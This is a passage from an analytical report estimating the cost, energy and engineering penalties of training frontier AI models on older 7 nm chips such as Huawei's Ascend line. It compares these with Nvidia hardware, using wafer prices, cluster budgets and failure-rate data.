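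Both figures are within the range that American companies reached on their own 7 nm chips. If they are right, Ascend clusters of this size don't waste unusually many cycles, and the penalty for using them comes mostly from the chips' lower peak performance and higher power use. But the figures come from Huawei, which sells the chips, and there is little independent confirmation, even of the models' origins. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei appeared to have derived Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller related model, from an Alibaba model. Huawei denied this. The origin matters because a model built from someone else's needs much less training.

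The Pangu runs also say little about Chinese factories, since TSMC may well have made the chips, as it did most early 910Cs.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image-generation model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. Some outlets then reported that Zhipu had also trained its flagship language model, GLM-5, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters' report on the GLM-5 launch mentioned Chinese chips, including Huawei's, only for running the model, so the training claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

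A model trained entirely on Ascend chips may still depend on earlier experiments run on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of spending on research computing at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax. Immature software also causes the most trouble when researchers test many small variations of a model, since each new idea may need code that nobody has yet tuned for the chip.

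### DeepSeek's failed run

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek reportedly still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model. The sources blamed unstable performance, slow links between chips and weaker software.

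None of those three problems is inherent to 7 nm transistors. OpenAI and Google had finished large runs on 7 nm chips three years earlier, and Huawei's own staff completed the Pangu runs at about the time DeepSeek was struggling. Most likely, the people who built the Ascend chips could train a large model on them, but nobody else could yet. That is still an obstacle for an outside actor, and no calculation based on peak FLOP/s would reveal it.

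DeepSeek has since moved towards Huawei in steps:

- In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.
- On September 30, DeepSeek released versions of several of its low-level software libraries for Ascend chips.
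- By December, it was using Ascend chips to serve V4.1 Flash to its users, and it published the code, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

The June result is the only one of the three that involves training, and it covers only the second stage. It is also small, since running 1,000 910Cs for a month at 30% utilisation would give about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twice the compute used to train GPT-3 but less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Feng (2026) covers the same announcement in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* and adds that Chinese chipmakers have done well at running models but still struggle with training them.

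The full test of training on older chips should come in 2027. DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation V5 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper's unnamed industry sources, cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the Ascend 950 as the main training chip. DeepSeek also reportedly wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026).

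A cluster of that size would be equivalent to about 88,000 H100s in BF16. At the 30% utilisation of Pangu Ultra MoE, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks and match Grok 4's training compute in a little over seven months. Training in FP8, which the 950DT supports, would roughly halve both times. The cluster would have about 20 times as many chips as Huawei used for Pangu Ultra, and synchronising the chips gets harder as their number grows, so 30% may be optimistic.

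Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips to succeed. They describe Huawei's software as already mature and think DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. They say the companies are partnering because DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs and Huawei has no frontier developer of its own to prove its chips. The first reason suggests that DeepSeek is choosing Ascend because it can't get better chips, so the move isn't evidence that Ascend is equally good.

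### Strong Chinese models and the chips behind them

People who doubt that export controls work often point out that the best Chinese models are close behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model (one whose files anybody can download). On December 3, 2026, the open-weight leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Skeptics of the controls argue that if Chinese developers are stuck with 7 nm chips and still only three months behind, older nodes must be good enough.

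The three-month lag is uncertain. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its files in November, and the gap has grown by a day every day since, so the estimate depends on when in the release cycle it is made. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release, and by December both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed unreleased models.

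Many of these models weren't trained on chips made on older nodes. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis for R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in about two months, and Moonshot also used H800s for Kimi K2, an ancestor of K3.1 Pro. The H800 is made on the same 5 nm-family process as the H100. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The claim is plausible given the evidence of smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries.

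Developers behind the leaders can also learn from them through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and nobody outside the three companies knows how much the exchanges improved their models. Developers can also learn legally from published research.

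If copying makes development cheaper, a company that can copy should need fewer experiments and could spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's but Zhipu's was not, and considered three companies too few to settle the question.

By Raschka's own numbers, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi. Amazon designs its own accelerators and can buy as many American chips as it likes, so its chips can't be why Ergo trails Kimi. A lag of a few months must therefore depend heavily on a company's budget, talent, release dates and effort.

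The lag also can't be converted into a cost or energy penalty, because a developer on older chips can either use more chips and electricity to release a model on the same day as everyone else, or train a smaller model and fall behind. If training compute grows fivefold a year, being three months behind corresponds to using about two-thirds as much compute as the leaders, and being ten months behind to about a quarter. Those figures ignore better training methods, which let a follower reach an old level of ability with less compute than the leader used. Nesov thinks that methods developed in 2026 may have cut the compute needed for a given level to about a third.

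Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence than the lag that older nodes can train frontier models. If most of a leading company's models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, training one would take at most about ten times the compute of a run Huawei has already done on 7 nm chips. But Anthropic could also afford the many experiments that made such efficient runs possible, and a follower would have to repeat them or copy their results.

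The case reports show that developers can finish runs of 10²⁵ FLOP on 7 nm chips, using between 8,000 and 25,000 of them for about three months. Companies rarely write technical reports about failed runs, so the published record probably makes training on Ascend look easier than it is. DeepSeek's trouble, for example, became public only through leaks. The reports contain much less information about cost. Measuring the penalty would require training the same model twice, once on older chips and once on newer ones, and comparing the electricity and hardware bills. The closest available comparison is between Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3, two mixture-of-experts models of similar size from the same half-year, but they differ in design, training data and software as well as in chips.

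## What the penalty costs in dollars

Without matching bills for old and new chips, any estimate of the cost penalty has to start from the prices of silicon, finished chips, buildings and electricity, and the result depends heavily on which prices are used. The best-known estimate, from CSET in 2020, is that older AI chips cost at least ten times as much to use. At recent prices, the estimated penalty for Huawei's 7 nm systems is a factor of 1.4 to 3.4.

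### The price of a processor at each node

CSET's 2020 report, by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, estimated TSMC's wafer price at each node and the resulting cost per processor.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Factory investment per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Factory cost charged to one wafer in 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
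| Other costs and profit per wafer | $2,990 | $4,498 | $7,016 | $12,753 |
| Price of a wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price of one processor | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Khan and Mann took the money TSMC had invested in factories and assumed that a factory loses 25.29% of its remaining value each year. TSMC's accounts showed that this loss of value made up 24.93% of its revenue, so they divided by that share to get a price:

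```
5 nm:  $16,746 × 0.2529 = $4,235 of factory cost per wafer
       $4,235 / 0.2493  = $16,988 per wafer
```

The processor in the last row is large, about 600 mm² at 5 nm. Dividing the wafer prices by the processor prices gives about 12 processors per wafer at 16/12 nm, 40 at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm. A 5 nm wafer costs more than four times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer but holds about six times as many processors. From 7 nm to 5 nm, the wafer price rose by about the same proportion as the number of processors per wafer, so the price per processor hardly changed.

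Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, objected to both steps of this calculation. TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten, so a new 5 nm factory loses less than 20% of its value in a year, and equipment more than five years old is fully written off. The second step gives every node the same profit margin, but TSMC doesn't pass on all the savings once its equipment is written off, so it earns a higher margin on old nodes than on new ones. Jones concluded that CSET's 90 nm prices were too low and its 5 nm prices too high, though not by a factor of ten. Jones's company, IC Knowledge, sells competing cost models, but the accounting rules are TSMC's own.

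Correcting only the write-off, to 20% a year for both nodes, would lower the cost of the 5 nm processor to about $190 and raise that of the 7 nm one to about $285. More recent figures for factory costs would raise the 5 nm cost again. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* puts the investment needed for 50,000 wafers a month at about $16 billion for 5 nm. That is $26,700 per wafer of yearly capacity, 60% more than CSET assumed, and writing it off over five years adds about $5,300 to the cost of each wafer. For 2 nm the investment is $28 billion to $30 billion, which adds close to $10,000 per wafer, so the newest nodes are becoming expensive too. In the scaling table in *Defying Moore*, a 7 nm transistor costs about a fifth more than a 5 nm one, which falls between these estimates.

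On any of these figures, a 7 nm processor from an efficient manufacturer costs at most about 50% more to make than a 5 nm processor with the same number of transistors. The difference is about $100 on a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

### What SMIC's 7 nm chips cost

SMIC, which has no EUV machines, is a less efficient manufacturer, and its 7 nm prices aren't public. The nearest estimate is for 5 nm. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) cites industry sources who thought SMIC's 5 nm wafers could cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and have a third of the yield. Adding that 50% to CSET's 7 nm price gives about $14,000 a wafer. SMIC has also raised its wafer prices by about 10% (Tom's Hardware, *China chipmaker SMIC raises wafer prices by about 10%*), but the uncertainty about yield matters much more.

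*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the lowest yields. It cites reports of 5 to 20% for Huawei's Ascend chips, compared with 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. Morgan Stanley estimated 30% for the Ascend 910B in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The 910C needs two dies of about 665 mm² each, and a wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size.

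| Manufacturer and yield | Working dies per wafer | Cost of the two dies in a 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 5% | 4 | $7,000 |
| SMIC, 20% | 16 | $1,750 |
| SMIC, 30% | 24 | $1,170 |
| SMIC, 70% | 56 | $500 |
| TSMC, 70%, at $9,346 a wafer | 56 | $330 |

Morgan Stanley put the 910C at 110,000 yuan, or about $15,000. This is probably the selling price, though Wccftech describes it as Huawei's cost. At that price, 384 chips would come to nearly three-quarters of the $8.2 million that buyers reportedly pay for a CloudMatrix 384. At a 30% yield, the two dies account for about 8% of the chip's price, and their share approaches half only if the yield falls to 5%. Low yields therefore limit how many chips Huawei can sell more than they raise the price of each one.

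Huawei seems to have designed its next chip around the problem. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly over the wafer, the yield is

```
yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)
```

A 30% yield on a 6.65 cm² die implies 0.18 defects per cm². At that rate, 48% of 4 cm² dies would work, and a wafer would supply about 34 chips instead of 12. Each chip would have 40% less silicon, but the wafer would produce 1.7 times as much working silicon.

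Processor dies also account for a shrinking share of an accelerator's component costs. HBM made up 63% of these costs for AI chips in 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Manufacturers using older nodes need this memory just as much as other manufacturers do.

### Where the factor of ten came from

If processors cost about the same on 7 nm and 5 nm, any large penalty must come from running them. Khan and Mann used this argument to support the factor of ten, and a companion CSET brief gave the same factor over a chip's three-year life.

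The conclusion depends on comparing the cost of electricity with the price of a bare processor. A leading-edge chip that draws 700 watts, like an H100 module, would use about $1,840 of electricity if it ran continuously for three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The next table shows the cost penalty for an older chip that has the same price and does the same work but uses two or ten times the energy.

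| What each chip costs | Electricity's share for the leading-edge chip | Penalty at twice the energy | Penalty at ten times the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $238, a bare 5 nm processor | 89% | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| $5,300, the cost of making an H100 | 26% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| $30,000, what buyers paid for an H100 in 2023 | 6% | 1.1 | 1.5 |

CSET's approach corresponds to the first row, where the cost penalty almost equals the energy penalty because electricity is nearly the whole bill. A company buying chips on the market is in the last row, where using ten times the energy raises the bill by only half. The middle row is the most relevant for a government that makes its own chips. That row's figure comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that an H100 costs about $5,300 to make and about $8,700 with its share of the server and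 network.

The CSET brief defines "state-of-the-art" as every node from 16 nm down, so its factor of ten describes chips made on nodes older than 16 nm. The factor is not an estimate of the gap between 7 nm and 5 nm, and Huawei's 7 nm chips count as state of the art under this definition.

### Energy's share of a training budget

Cottier and colleagues' main purpose was to estimate what developers had spent on training frontier models up to 2023. They charged each training run for the value its hardware lost in the meantime, assuming that AI chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones come out. For the final training run alone, leaving out staff, the average bill consisted of:

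- AI chips, 44%
- the rest of the servers, 29%
- the network between servers, 17%
- energy, 9%

Hardware made up an estimated 47 to 64% of the full cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3), GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including experiments and failed runs. Staff made up 29 to 49% and energy only 2 to 6%.

Energy's share of the cost is similar in newer estimates. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. A related Epoch AI model puts the total at $8.5 billion a year, with construction and equipment costs spread over their lifetimes. Running costs, of which electricity is only a part, are therefore about 11% of the total. Renting that much computing power costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity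 costs about $790 million a year, or 6 to 8% of the rent.

xAI's Colossus gives another check. Pilz and colleagues put its hardware at about $7 billion and its power at 300 MW. If xAI writes the hardware off over four years and pays 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to 12% of the two combined.

Energy is 9% of the bill, so an energy penalty of 2.3 (the figure for the CloudMatrix 384) raises the total by only 0.09 × 1.3, or 12%. The rest of the cost penalty has to come from the price of the hardware and from the buildings and power supply around it.

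### A budget for one large run

Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, completed in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

```
90 days           = 7.776 million seconds
peak speed needed = 5 × 10²⁶ / (7.776 million × 0.35)
                  = 1.837 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 183,700 PFLOP/s

NVL72:        183,700 / 180 = 1,021 racks,   drawing 148 MW
CloudMatrix:  183,700 / 300 = 613 systems,   drawing 343 MW
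```

The budget below uses $3.3 million for an NVL72, near the middle of the range estimated earlier, and $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix. Both buyers write the hardware off over four years, which is about how long a generation of AI chips stays in use for frontier training, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). The other prices come from ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* Industrial electricity averages 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6 cents in China, a data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build in the United States, and cooling and other overheads add 11% to the power. The budget assumes the buildings are written off over ten years, and it leaves out staff and the network between systems.

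| | NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 73,500 | 235,000 | 3.2 |
| Power, with cooling | 164 MW | 380 MW | 2.3 |
| Electricity used | 355 GWh | 822 GWh | 2.3 |
| Purchase price of hardware | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | 1.5 |
| Hardware charged to the run | $208 million | $310 million | 1.5 |
| Building charged to the run | $41 million | $94 million | 2.3 |
| Electricity at 9 cents | $32 million | $74 million | 2.3 |
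| Total at 9 cents | $281 million | $478 million | 1.7 |
| Electricity at 6 cents | $21 million | $49 million | 2.3 |
| Total at 6 cents | $270 million | $453 million | 1.7 |

Cutting the price of electricity by a third barely changes the penalty. The equipment that delivers power adds more to the cost than the electricity does. Each extra megawatt adds about $10 million to construction costs and about $0.8 million a year to the electricity bill. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, which summarises an analysis by the brokerage Bernstein, attributes close to a third of a data centre's cost to mechanical and electrical systems such as generators, transformers and backup power. Less efficient chips need more of this equipment.

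Several of the assumptions are debatable, and the next table changes them one at a time.

| Change | Cost penalty |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| NVL72 at $2.6 million, CloudMatrix at $8 million | 2.0 |
| Huawei's customer builds in China at $6 million per MW and pays 6 cents | 1.5 |
| Both write off their hardware in one year | 1.6 |
| Both get hardware for a quarter of the price | 2.0 |
| Staff costs added, equal for both | 1.4 to 1.5 |
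| Nvidia's customer trains in FP8 | 3.4 |

The prices in the second row come from ChinaTalk. Its NVL72 price is probably too low, since it is less than the earlier estimate for the 72 chips alone.

The one-year write-off reflects doubts about how long AI chips last. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that technical analyses put their useful life at one to three years, partly because of heat and electrical stress. A shorter life raises both bills but slightly lowers the ratio between them, because Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in hardware prices than in power. An agreement that stopped progress in AI chips would have the opposite effect, because existing chips would lose value only through wear and hardware would become a smaller part of every training bill.

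If an H100 costs $8,700 to make and Colossus cost xAI $35,000 per chip, hardware costs about a quarter of its price to make. A government paying only production costs could then carry out the run on CloudMatrix systems for about $245 million, less than the $281 million an American company would spend at Nvidia's prices. But Nvidia's profit isn't a cost to the United States as a whole. If hardware is counted at production cost on both sides, the penalty is a factor of 2.0, which is closer to the energy penalty because power makes up more of the bill. Huawei's production costs may be more than a quarter of its selling price if SMIC's yields are as low as some estimates suggest.

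The staff row uses Cottier and colleagues' range of 29 to 49% for staff's share of the leading-edge developer's costs. The calculation applies the final run's penalty to experiments too, and holds staff costs equal for both developers. Equal staff costs are generous to the developer using older chips, given how much engineering time DeepSeek and Huawei spent on a run that failed.

The largest factor in the table is the 910C's lack of FP8 circuits, which doubles the penalty. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has FP8 circuits but may be a worse buy for 16-bit arithmetic. It has no official price, but Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 in its report on Huawei, compared with $40,000 for the B300, Nvidia's latest Blackwell chip. At those prices, the B300 delivers about twice as much computation per dollar in both BF16 and FP8, and 3.4 times as much in FP4. The two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar.

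ChinaTalk did a similar calculation for two 400 MW data centres over three years, one in the United States filled with NVL72 racks and one in China filled with CloudMatrix systems. The listed costs add up to about $10.4 billion for the American site and $6.9 billion for the Chinese one, which would have about half the usable computing power. That makes the Chinese site 1.3 times as expensive per unit of usable computing power. ChinaTalk assumes that memory limits both systems, so that the CloudMatrix reaches 82% of its peak speed and the NVL72 reaches 64%. Both figures are well above the 30 to 46% that the 7 nm training runs achieved. Using peak speeds instead, the Chinese site is 1.7 times as expensive per unit of computing power.

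These totals cover only 90 days of the hardware's life, but someone has to pay the full price up front. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million, according to Cottier and colleagues, compared with $40 million charged to the final run. In the worked example, hardware and buildings cost $5.0 billion for the NVL72 cluster and $8.8 billion for the CloudMatrix cluster. An established company can use or rent out its chips after the run, but an outside actor that secretly builds a cluster for a single model may have no other use for it and would then bear the full $8.8 billion.

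### Old Nvidia chips

The same budget can be worked out for chips like the A100, made on 7 nm, and the V100, made on 12 nm. IFP assumes that a server's purchase price is proportional to its rental price, which was $41.24 an hour for a server with eight B300s, $11.00 for eight A100s and $3.76 for eight V100s. If a B300 server costs about $530,000, as IFP estimated, an A100 server costs about $141,000 and a V100 server about $48,000.

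| | A100 servers | V100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 73,600 | 184,000 |
| AI chips | 589,000 | 1,470,000 |
| Power, with cooling | 531 MW | 714 MW |
| Hardware charged to the run | $641 million | $547 million |
| Building charged to the run | $131 million | $176 million |
| Electricity at 9 cents | $103 million | $139 million |
| Total | $875 million | $862 million |
| Cost penalty compared with NVL72 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

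The run costs about the same on either chip, because the V100's low price makes up for the extra power and space it uses. Old chips may not stay this cheap. CNAS (2026) found that demand for AI chips had raised prices by more than better efficiency had lowered them.

With older chips, the surrounding equipment and power start to dominate the total cost. By Cottier and colleagues' figures, a complete server costs about 1.7 times as much as the AI chips inside it. The rest of the servers, the buildings and the electricity come to about $490 million for the A100s and $540 million for the V100s. A developer who got these chips for free would still pay 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as one who bought the NVL72 racks at full price.

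The network would add more. IFP includes it in its estimate that a cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same FP8 speed. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. IFP's reference cluster of B300s spends 71% of its budget on servers, 19% on the network and 10% on energy. It takes 2.25 H200 servers to match one B300 server, and each H200 server costs less and draws less power:

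```
servers:  0.71 × 2.25 × (22.58 / 41.24) = 0.87
network:  0.19 × 2.25                   = 0.43
energy:   0.10 × 2.25 × (10.2 / 15.1)   = 0.15
total                                   = 1.45
```

That 45% is the cost of an older design with half as much processor silicon per chip, not of an older node, since both chips come from TSMC's 5 nm family. IFP's estimate for the B30A, a proposed half-size B300 for the Chinese market, isolates the effect of size. A cluster of B30As would cost 24% more than a B300 cluster with equal performance, and 19 percentage points of that would come from needing twice as many network connections.

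The same formula works for the A100 and V100, which IFP listed alongside the H200. IFP's figure of 5 PFLOP/s for an A100 server is twice the sum of the eight chips' FP16 peaks, probably because it includes sparsity, so the table below uses 2.5 PFLOP/s.

| Cost, with the B300 cluster as 1 | H200 | A100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers needed to match one B300 server | 2.25 | 14.4 | 36 |
| Servers | 0.87 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
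| Network | 0.43 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Energy | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Total, B300 in FP8 | 1.45 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Total, every chip in a 16-bit format | 1.45 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

IFP probably overestimates network costs for the older chips because it assumes the same cost per chip regardless of speed. That is reasonable for an H200, but a V100 has about an eighteenth of the B300's 16-bit speed and could use slower, cheaper links. The 16-bit total for the A100 agrees with the 3.1 in the dollar budget, although the two calculations use different reference systems and the budget counts buildings in place of IFP's network costs.

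Training on V100s costs ten times as much as training on B300s in FP8, the same factor CSET gave. Two-thirds of the V100 cost comes from connecting many slow chips, and electricity accounts for only 8%.

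## Using more chips, more power and longer runs

A state could afford to pay 1.7 times as much for a training run, and perhaps ten times as much. The extra money only helps if more chips, more electricity and longer runs can make up for using worse chips. Adding chips is the hardest engineering problem of the three, because the chips in a training run can't work independently.

### How chips share the work

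In each step of a training run, every chip processes some text and calculates corrections to the model. The chips combine their corrections before starting the next step, so they all wait for the slowest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others when Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on 16,000 GPUs.

Chips also exchange data within each step, because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Meta divided the work in four ways:

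- Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix among several chips.
- Context parallelism splits a long piece of text.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers of the model to different chips.
- Data parallelism gives different text to separate copies of the model.

Splitting a matrix across chips needs the fastest links, so Meta usually does it inside one server. Separate copies of the model can work over slower links and be placed much further apart.

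The mathematics of matrix multiplication shows why spreading work more thinly costs time. When p chips multiply two matrices with N rows and N columns, a standard method gives

```
arithmetic per chip     ∝ N³ / p
data exchanged per chip ∝ N² / √p
```

When four older chips replace one leading-edge chip, each does a quarter of the arithmetic but still exchanges half as much data. Suppose the leading-edge chip spends 16 seconds of a 20-second step on arithmetic and 4 seconds exchanging data. If each older chip is a quarter as fast, the arithmetic still takes 16 seconds. If its links are also a quarter as fast, the exchange takes 8 seconds and the step takes 24. If its links are as fast as the leading-edge chip's, the exchange takes 2 seconds and the step takes 18. Slower chips therefore lose time mainly when their links are slow too, which is a good reason for Huawei to spend so much on optical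 modules.

Faster links don't remove the delay caused by distance. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. A message there takes 7 times as long to reach a nearby rack as to reach another GPU in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone of the building and 30 times as long to reach another building. A cluster with three times as many chips fills more racks and probably more buildings.

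So far, the measured losses from adding chips are small. Llama 3's utilisation fell from 43% on 8,000 GPUs to 41% on 16,000. There is less evidence for Chinese chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, by Tech Buzz China, reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is true, that cluster was about six times the size of the one Huawei used for Pangu Ultra.

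### Failures in large clusters

A larger cluster has more parts that can break. In most training systems, one broken GPU stops the whole run, which then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. About 78% of the unexpected ones came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times.

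The next table includes newer figures. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time that a cluster spends making progress.

| Job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | – |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,000 | 2.7 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
| Meta, 2026 | 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95 to 97% |
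| Meta, 2026 | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new method |

The times for the two older Meta jobs come from *TrainMover* (2024), and the ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The 2.6-hour figure is calculated from Salpekar and colleagues' rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight GPUs per server.

According to *SPARe* (2026), the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs for jobs with more than 32 of them. If the 1,024-GPU job is the baseline, the Llama 3 run should have failed every half hour. It ran about five times longer than that between failures, so the quality of the hardware and its maintenance matters as much as the number of GPUs. The 100,000-GPU cluster failed every 18 minutes, but the rule predicts every 50 minutes based on the 32,000-GPU job.

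Restarting also takes longer in a larger cluster. Meta's software needed 17 seconds to set up the connections among 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. A full restart at that size took 10 minutes, which left 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. Meta's new method divides the cluster into several groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue training, which cuts the pause to 3 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues found no meaningful loss of accuracy, though they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

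Developers must also save the model more often as failures become more frequent. *SPARe* gives a formula for the best interval, where s is the time a save takes, f the time between failures and r the time to restart:

```
best interval = s + √(s² + 2s(f + r))
```

If a save takes 30 seconds and a restart takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is 14 minutes when failures come every three hours and 6 minutes when they come every 18 minutes. If training stops during each save, saving takes up 3.5% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second.

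These figures give a rough idea of how failures would affect the worked budget's clusters of 73,500 Blackwell chips and 235,000 Ascend 910Cs. The table assumes that both kinds of chip fail equally often and ignores the work lost since the last save.

| | 73,500 chips | 235,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Higher failure rate, 10-minute pause | 59% | no progress |
| Higher failure rate, 3-minute pause | 88% | 61% |
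| Lower failure rate, 10-minute pause | 85% | 53% |
| Lower failure rate, 3-minute pause | 96% | 86% |

With Meta's new method, the Ascend cluster would need 11 to 44% more time, relative to the Nvidia cluster, than its peak performance suggests. Without it, the Ascend cluster might not finish at all. Memory faults make the comparison slightly worse for older chips, because HBM faults were the largest cause of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, at 23%, and the Ascend cluster has 3.2 times as many HBM stacks.

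An outside actor can read about these methods but still has to build them. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up connections on only 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds, five times as long as Meta needed for 98,000. Trial runs also take time. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, note that developers usually scale up through a series of smaller test runs, and suspect that these runs are partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

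### Power supply

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with enough power for 1,037 MW of computing equipment. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

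Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds Ascend chips equal to 81,000 H100s and draws 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its capacity at 7% of that of xAI's Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 uses about 0.8 kW per H100e. The Huawei site therefore uses about 2.6 times as much power for the same peak performance, close to the 2.3 times calculated for the CloudMatrix 384. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI used known chip efficiencies to make its estimates.

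China could easily supply that extra power. It added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Wind and solar, which run only part of the time, made up 80% of this. Even if the new plants averaged only a fifth of their rated output, they would supply about 109 GW on average. All the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. On the same assumption, an average day's additions would more than cover the extra 216 MW that the Ascend cluster in the worked budget needs.

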